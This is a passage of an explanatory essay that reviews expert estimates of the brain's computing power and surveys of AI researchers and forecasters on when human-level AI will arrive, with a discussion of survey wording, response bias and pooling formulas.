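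Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who criticised the report for neglecting system identification, gave his own answer in the same 2014 interview with MIRI. The interviewer asked about an emulation that could fill a person's social role, such as doing their job, a question closer to what forecasters want to know. Koene's "hunch (strictly a hunch!)" was that the timing of spikes would often be enough, with more detail needed in some places or at some times. He cited as evidence Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which uses patterns of spikes to replace a part of the brain involved in memory. He thought it less likely that anyone would have to map every protein in the brain.

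### Carlsmith's interviews

Carlsmith lists 33 external experts who talked with him, 25 in neuroscience and eight in other fields, including physics. He also drew on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Six more neuroscientists, whom he doesn't name, read or commented on a later draft. Sandberg and Hanson are on his list, so his interviews overlap slightly with the Oxford workshop.

He spoke to people who had relevant expertise and were willing to talk, and didn't try to find a representative sample. He found some of them through other interviewees or through professional connections, sometimes a few steps removed. He thinks this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. That seems right, since someone who thinks the brain is too complicated for such a calculation is less likely to agree to discuss it.

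He published notes from many of the conversations after the experts approved them. The notes aren't verbatim and don't include some of the comments he relied on, but readers can use them to check much of what he attributes to each person. He doesn't report a range of FLOP/s from every expert, so readers can't calculate a median or a spread. He gave weight to the experts' intuitions as well as their factual claims, and formed his own view. He says he is a philosopher by training and not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics.

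Anthony Zador was among those who favoured simple models of neurons. He thought that an integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, or something like it, captures what a neuron contributes to the brain's function. He also doubted that neuroscientists had missed any major parts of the brain after studying it for so long. Chris Eliasmith uses neuron models of this kind to build large simulations that can recognise numbers and predict how sequences continue.

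Markus Meister argued that people overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are, because our movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits of information per second. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a short answer can take a lot of computation to find. For example, researchers used about 900 years of processor time to factor a number only about 800 bits long.

Erik De Schutter was much less willing to simplify. He said that many of the field's common simplifications come closer to habit than to solid science. Nobody can check them against real neurons without reliable recordings of a neuron's inputs and outputs. Eric Jonas thought that processing in dendrites could conceivably raise the computation by one to five orders of magnitude over a model that just adds up inputs. He also distrusted the tendency to assume that the brain does whatever is currently popular in machine learning.

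Stephen Larson's doubts came from his work on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Larson said that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. He thought very simple neuron models were unlikely to be enough. The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to build a working model. It is weaker evidence about how many FLOP/s a model needs, because a shortage of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The worm may also be a poor guide to the human brain. Koene told MIRI that its neurons don't spike and that each does a sophisticated job on its own, so he compared them to 302 different brain regions.

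Eve Marder studies one of the best-understood circuits in biology, a group of about 30 neurons that controls rhythmic muscle movements in the stomachs of crustaceans. Her group can reproduce the rhythms with models that ignore each neuron's shape. In a related study, researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms, which suggests that a model needn't get every detail right. But Marder pointed out that the real circuit also moves smoothly from one mode of operation to another, which most models can't reproduce. The circuit therefore provides evidence both for and against the view that simple models are enough.

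The physicists mattered mostly for the upper limit. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about energy thought matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits the brain could erase each second, probably by several orders of magnitude. Michael Frank disagreed because he thought some of the brain's computation might waste almost no energy, which would undermine the limit.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

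In an appendix, Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to run the type of brain model that best fits the evidence from counting spikes and synapses.

| FLOP/s required | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| More than 10²¹ | 5% |

These are his own probabilities, not an average of what the experts told him. Their median is slightly above 10¹⁵, which he rounds to "around 10¹⁵". He also says it's more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities. That probability is higher than the 45% the table gives for values below 10¹⁵ because the table covers only one type of model. A program that works differently could do the same tasks with less computing power.

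The Oxford workshop's whole range, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, is in the top quarter of Carlsmith's distribution. Much of the gap comes from how Sandberg and Bostrom converted levels of detail into FLOP/s, and from the difference between copying a brain and matching what it can do. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Carlsmith's experts and the workshop's disagreed sharply about biology.

The selection effects matter most for the 25% probability that Carlsmith gives to values above 10¹⁷. He treats 10¹⁷ as a high estimate partly because it would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. He has the impression that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view on the subject, perhaps a majority, would consider this more than is needed to perform the brain's tasks. That impression comes partly from his interviewees, who he admits may lean towards low estimates.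 This possible bias is a reason to move some probability towards higher values, although the interviews don't show how much.

### Asking 312 neuroscientists about memory

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is the most systematic of the three efforts, but also the least direct. It surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. People in the first group had published research on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. People in the second were listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

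| | Engram researchers | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Completed surveys | 25 | 205 |
| Payment for completing it | $75 | $20 |

With response rates this low, the people who answered could differ from those who didn't. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for brain emulation had no special reason to open it. Emil Kendziorra, a co-author, works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in whether preserved brains keep their memories. He and his colleagues published the full questionnaire, so readers can judge whether its wording was fair.

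The 28 questions covered the respondents' backgrounds, how the brain stores memories, brain preservation and the prospects for emulation. None of the questions reported in the article was about FLOP/s or any other measure of computing power. The survey is still useful to forecasters because it shows which biological details neuroscientists think are important, at least for memory.

Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory is mainly lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. They agreed much less about how finely someone would have to examine a brain to read a memory from it. The only features that a majority ruled out were those at the atomic level or smaller. A majority also thought the person would have to record the types and locations of at least some individual molecules.

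These answers are easier to reconcile if we separate measuring a brain from running a model of it. A scientist might have to count the receptor molecules at a synapse to find out how strong it is, but the model may then need only a single number for that strength. Koene similarly told MIRI that emulation would probably require more detailed data to set a model's parameters than to run most of it. So the disagreement about scale shouldn't be read as support for simulating the brain's chemistry at 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

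The 70.5% figure mildly supports estimates based on synapses, but the brain does more than store memories. Someone could agree that memories are in the synapses and still think that dendrites do a great deal of processing before a neuron fires, which the survey doesn't cover.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain that had been perfectly preserved by fixing it with chemicals and then cooling it, which keeps its structure but stops all activity. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that at least some long-term memories could in theory be decoded from it. But the answers had two peaks, near 10% and 75%, so relatively few people held a view close to the median. A statistical test also suggested more than one peak (p = 0.011).

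Expertise didn't explain the split. The engram researchers had a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all respondents, people who rated themselves as more expert on memory gave almost the same answers as everyone else. The strongest correlation was between a person's own probability and their guess about what other neuroscientists would say (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People on each side seem to assume that most of the field agrees with them. This may be why a 2016 review claimed "a clear consensus" that memories are stored in particular groups of synapses.

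The respondents also estimated when someone would first emulate a whole brain. The median years for a 50% chance were 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. For the human brain, the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. The date of 2125 is approximate, because the only choices after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never".

Using 2125 as an AI timeline would be a mistake, because building an emulation requires scanning a brain and working out what its cells do, and AI developers can skip both steps. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, writes that many neuroscientists think these steps are beyond current technology and computing power. Carlsmith, who asked only about matching the brain's abilities, concluded that a 2020 supercomputer already performed enough FLOP/s to cover the estimates he found most plausible.

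### Why the experts disagree

Carlsmith attributes the experts' disagreement to different defaults. Some, like Meister, start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for strong evidence that the brain's tasks need anything more. Others, like Larson, start with the full biological complexity of the cell and ask for strong evidence that it's safe to leave something out. Strong evidence is rare in either direction, so both groups mostly keep their defaults.

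Research on the retina shows how the same result can support both positions. In a 2016 talk, Meister described a simple model whose predictions had an 80% correlation with the activity of real retinal cells responding to a natural film. The real cells' responses to repeated showings had only about an 85% to 90% correlation with each other, so the model was almost as good as it could be. Someone who starts with simple models would see this as close to success.

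Someone who starts with complexity can reply that what a model misses may be important. Stephen Baccus, another of Carlsmith's interviewees, gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes, an error that might barely change the correlation. Carlsmith similarly argues that it's possible to predict a lot about a conversation, such as its volume and who speaks when, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

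Larson added that the successes may be a biased sample, because scientists have succeeded with the parts of the brain that happen to be simple. Those parts may instead have been easier to study, since most of the successes involve cells close to the senses or muscles, where it's easier to measure what goes in and what comes out. That's much harder deeper in the brain, and Marder thinks you can't tell which details matter until you know what a circuit is for.

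The experts even drew opposite conclusions from evolution. De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, so we should expect to find a lot of it. A physicist and a neuroscientist argued that the first neurons probably did something very simple and that evolution mostly rearranged them, since human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals. Without an independent way to measure how much a neuron computes, we can't tell from evolution which argument is right.

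Many of the interviewees admitted that views on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, from their training, or from wanting their own research to be important or manageable. Carlsmith also had a vague impression that experts who favour simplicity or complexity on one issue tend to favour it on others. If so, an expert's belief in simple synapses, simple dendrites and learning that needs little computation may reflect a single general preference. Konrad Kording is an exception to this pattern. He favoured a low estimate for learning, in which it roughly doubles the computation, but he also stressed how non-linear neurons are and suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as it learns.

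Larson recommended planning around the most conservative estimates while it's unclear how much can be simplified. That's reasonable when deciding how large a computer to buy for a simulation, but a forecaster needs to know how likely the worst case is. A forecaster who uses the worst case as the median will predict dates that are too late.

### Whether neuroscientists are the right experts

The case for asking neuroscientists is that they know the facts that go into the calculation, and outsiders often get these wrong. For example, the experts Carlsmith talked to tended to use 1 to 10 spikes per second, while Bostrom, a philosopher, had assumed 100. Neuroscientists can also say which of the brain's chemical signals are fast and common enough to affect a task that takes a few seconds.

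The case against relying on neuroscientists' judgement is that they rarely have to answer the forecaster's question, which is about what computer programs can do. Carlsmith found few attempts to answer it in the academic literature. Neuroscientists choose models that help them understand the brain and that they can run and fit to their data, so the popularity of simple models is only weak evidence that simple models are enough. A very detailed model can likewise be worth building for what researchers learn from it, even if no task requires that much detail.

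Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, remarked that it's hard to think of any calculation where a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would be useful because of a property that simpler components lack. His argument needs no new measurements of the brain, but it could be wrong if real neurons do something useful that nobody has recognised yet. A neuroscientist is more likely than a computer scientist to discover that.

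The work of estimating the brain's computing power is best divided between two groups. Neuroscientists should estimate how many signals there are and which ones could matter, and people who write efficient programs should estimate how many operations each signal takes. Neither group has much evidence about whether a simplified brain could still do a person's job, because nobody has built one. Morgan's warning about people who know a great deal but have little basis for a prediction applies to both.

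In 2020 Carlsmith listed more standardised and representative data on expert opinion as work still to be done. No standardised survey of the FLOP/s needed to match the brain seems to have appeared since. Neuroscientists have answered surveys on other subjects. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, asked them whether their field is coherent and how funding cuts will change it, and about half said that it is becoming more fragmented. Anyone designing a survey on FLOP/s would have to specify whether the question is about copying a brain or matching its abilities. They would also have to ask separately about the biology and about how to convert it into FLOP/s, because otherwise two people who agree about how neurons work could still give answers a thousand times apart.

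## Surveys that ask when AI will match humans

Researchers have surveyed experts about the date of human-level AI since the 1970s, so there is far more data on dates than on the brain's computing power. The results are hard to compare because the organisers used different definitions of human-level AI and asked different groups of people. The two most useful recent sources are the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025.

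### Early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the few details he published. Only 1% chose ten years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. Michie didn't explain what the other 38% thought.

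A 2006 conference at Dartmouth College brought together prominent AI researchers, including the surviving members of the 1956 meeting there that helped found the field. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, gave much earlier dates. They gave a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. People who attend a conference on AGI usually think it's a realistic goal, which probably explains much of the difference.

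In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to survey a wider range of people by inviting four groups. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
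| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 |

The overall median is the same as the AGI group's and ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. The AGI group gave 42% of the answers, partly because its members were much more likely to reply than the others. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so people in those groups knew who was running the survey. If more people from Greece had replied, the overall median would probably have been later.

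### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 and kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) but used a much stricter definition. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The organisers told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A date for HLMI is therefore when machines could do all the work, which may be long before they actually do it.

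The organisers asked a separate, randomly chosen set of respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The machines don't have to exist yet, as long as they "could be built".

Katja Grace, who has led every round, repeated the survey in 2022 with almost the same questions. She and her colleagues wrote to half of the researchers who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%). In 2023 they invited everyone they could find who had published the year before at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded (15%). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a small trial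 in which 1,003 people were offered payment and another 1,003 were not. The offer raised the response rate substantially, so the organisers paid everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

To keep the survey short, they gave each respondent only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

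| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-odds date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The shift is too large to be chance (p = 0.0001 among the respondents whose answers Grace and colleagues tested). The four venues added in 2023 don't explain it either, because authors from those venues and authors from the two original conferences differed by only about three months on HLMI. The dates for FAOL have varied more, possibly because only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

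A single date does not show how much respondents disagree. Among those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, but the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Respondents seem to underestimate this disagreement. When the organisers asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher, only 10% answered "a lot".

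The organisers also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same pace. This simple projection has the median area reaching human level in 19 years, not far from the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, so assuming a constant pace probably gives too late a date. The date could also be too early for HLMI, because AI could reach human level in half of its research areas and still be unable to do many human tasks.

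AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In October 2025, Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but they don't seem to have appeared since. The 2047 date therefore records what AI researchers thought in October 2023. People still use it as a current figure, and Sarma and colleagues cited it in April 2026.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether results changed because experts changed their minds or because different experts answered. The Forecasting Research Institute began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The economists and policy experts add knowledge of investment and regulation. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who have accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400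 members of the American public.

The institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than 90% of their colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
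- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The experts' median probability was 80%. On that assumption, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

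It would be easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but that date applies only if AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance, we have to multiply by 80%:

| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 0.8 × 100% = 80% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. If the chance rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% at the midpoint, about 2057. Ignoring the condition makes the 50% date look about seven years earlier than the experts think it is.

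This calculation is only approximate, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median year. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, they give it a 30%, 70% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, and multiplying them gives 40%. But multiplying each expert's two estimates first gives 30%, 56% and 30%, and the median of those is 30%.

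If the experts who think AGI is most likely to arrive this century also expect it soonest, the same person gives both median answers and the error disappears. That pattern seems plausible, so 40% by 2050 is probably close to correct. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panellist's answers together before taking the median.

LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 aren't the same kind of date. AI Impacts recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years in its 2023 analysis, so its 2047 allows for HLMI never coming. The comparable LEAP date is 2057. Most differences between the definitions should also make LEAP's AGI come sooner than HLMI, because it doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. But LEAP's definition is stricter in requiring that AGI be on sale and that most of the panel accept that it exists.

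The two surveys had different respondents, definitions and ways of combining answers, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more sceptical since 2023. Panellists' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 actually rose between mid-2025 and the eighth wave. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture scores 9.

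### Tasks, occupations, years and probabilities

The largest wording effect in these surveys is the difference between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). In 2023 the even-odds dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. The gap was more than 60 years in the earlier rounds too. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be explained by more sceptical people happening to get the question about occupations.

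The gap is surprising because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should presumably be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all occupations.

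Respondents may also think a job is more than a list of tasks. Connacher Murphy, an author of the first LEAP report, has said that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions mean the same thing. If he is right, some of the 69-year gap exists because respondents expect two different events at different times. But for this to explain a gap that large, respondents would have to believe that machines could do every task decades before they could do every job.

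Asking for a year instead of a probability has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The answers should reflect the same beliefs, but the first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) and the second group's after 34 years (2057).

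The effect is easy to see in the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski lists before any curve-fitting:

| Event | When respondents gave years | When respondents gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

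The same survey's median answers include a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2043 (top left cell) and only a 10% chance by 2073 (bottom right cell). Someone could report either as the view of AI researchers.

Nobody has established why asking for probabilities produces later dates, but it may come from the tendency Morgan described to stay too close to the first figure named. A person who has just given five years for a 10% chance may feel that 20 years is already a big step up for 50%. Someone asked instead for the probability within ten years may start near zero and move up too slowly. AI Impacts asks both ways and combines the answers, which is better than choosing one, although the truth may not lie in the middle.

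The organisers kept the wording almost constant between 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't explain the change in forecasts. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when HLMI will arrive.

Adamczewski found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely than those for FAOL, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. He recommends a single forecast that combines both. His version reaches a 50% chance in 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI date, though part of that gap arises because he also averaged the answers differently. A combined forecast makes it harder to pick the more convenient number, but it only makes sense if both groups were predicting roughly the same event, and he has only moderate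 confidence in combining them.

The most extreme wording effect comes from a question about risk. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

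This experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples. Grace doubts that the effect carries over to AI researchers. She argues that someone who means a tiny number but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would say 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI, and have presumably come across other small probabilities, don't give lower answers. Her arguments are a reasonable defence of the 5% figure for extinction, but they don't replace running the experiment on researchers.

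Forecasts of dates should suffer less from this problem, since most of the probabilities are 10% or more and few people confuse probabilities that large with tiny ones. Very low answers, such as the median of 0% for FAOL within ten years, need more care because some respondents may have meant one in 200 and others one in a million.

### Predicting what other panellists will say

LEAP asked people to predict each other's opinions. Its first wave, in 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, which made it look as if experts gave rapid progress a 23%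 chance.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that share.

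The two numbers can sometimes be close. Suppose a panellist sees a 30% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 5% to choose "rapid" anyway. Their average expectation for the vote is:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%

That's almost the same as their probability. But if they answer with the single most likely result, they will say 5%. Another panellist may be certain that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". That person would also answer 30%, but the answer would reflect expected disagreement rather than a probability. Nobody can convert the answers into probabilities without knowing how each panellist read the question.

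Murphy replied that asking about the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accurate answers, even though no official source will announce which scenario came true. That's an advantage, but a share of the vote still isn't a probability. The institute accepted this point, and by 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its online announcement.

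Bouchard also objected that the scenarios had no option low enough for panellists who expected AI to stagnate. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Murphy answered that panellists who expected stagnation could still choose slow progress as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level in 2025.

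Asking for the "best match" settles where to put a stagnation forecast, but people may still have treated the middle scenario as the normal one and might have answered differently if the range had started lower. The only way to find out is to give different panellists different sets of scenarios, as AI Impacts does with its questions. Murphy said the institute was including tests of wording in LEAP and would publish more about them.

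The AGI question from 2026 avoids the main error. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree AGI exists, which either happens or doesn't, so the 80% is a probability, though one about opinion. If people keep raising their standards as AI improves, the panel could take years to agree that a system meets the definition, and a panellist who expects this should give a later date for agreement than for AGI itself.

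### Who gets asked and who answers

Dates also depend on whom the organisers invite. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that volunteers who took its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI being better than people at every cognitive task. This is an easier milestone than HLMI because it leaves out physical work. But people who forecast AI in their free time also tend to expect a lot from it.

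In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the newest systems, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and they benefit if it succeeds, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from their knowledge.

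In LEAP, the median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts showed little sign of differing as groups in the first three waves. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them were statistically significant, and about 20 would be expected by chance.

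AI Impacts invited every author from the leading venues, so it did not have to judge who counts as an expert. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, so even a survey that every AI researcher answered could lean towards early dates. Sarma and colleagues list this kind of selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

The 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond are also a problem for AI Impacts. In the discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly, a commenter, argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replied that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. This shows that AI Impacts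 ran its survey competently, but not that the people who didn't respond agree with those who did, since other large surveys may be biased too.

Her evidence about the respondents is more useful. The invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that it included questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a special interest in it can't have dominated the results.

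The organisers also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. These gaps would bias the survey's dates only if the people who didn't respond would have given different ones. Neither citations nor time in the field significantly affected forecasts for HLMI.

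People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. They made up about 39% of the respondents who gave both a date and a region, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Correcting for this would make the overall date about 0.8 years earlier (7% of 11 years).

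A comparison like this can't detect people who stayed away because of their opinions if they match the respondents in sex, region and seniority. When the organisers asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, too few to support any estimate. Two of them said they had declined partly to avoid the effects they expected such research to have.

Grace's strongest argument against bias is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it very unlikely that worried researchers produced the 5% by answering in greater numbers. She doesn't report the same check for HLMI dates, although the data are public. She also suggests paying some people much more than $50. If the extra money brought in researchers who would otherwise have refused, the organisers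 could compare their dates with everyone else's and estimate how much the missing 85% matter.

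## Combining many answers by formula

AI Impacts used a formula to combine 1,714 people's answers into one date for HLMI, 2047. A different formula could have given a different date from the same answers. Combining several people's probabilities into one by formula is called pooling, and statisticians don't agree on how to do it. Genest and Zidek surveyed the methods in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). Clemen and Winkler concluded in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (1999) that no single process is best in all circumstances.

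### Five formulas

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle answers when there is an even number of them. If three experts put the chance of AI arriving by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 20%. To combine the experts' whole distributions, a forecaster can take the median of their probabilities for each year.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

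p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is one expert's probability and w₁ is that expert's weight. The weights add up to 1. Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on tests, but AI Impacts weights everyone equally.

The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. With equal weights, the pooled probability of each possible outcome x is:

p(x) = c × [p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x)]^(1/n)

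The number c rescales the results so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. We can weight experts unequally by raising each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight.

The geometric mean of odds works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 (three to one). The formula multiplies the odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back:

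o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o / (1 + o)

For a yes-or-no question this is the same as the logarithmic pool, as Eric Neyman explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

Quantile averaging takes the average of the experts' values at each probability:

Q(q) = [Q₁(q) + Q₂(q) + … + Qₙ(q)] / n

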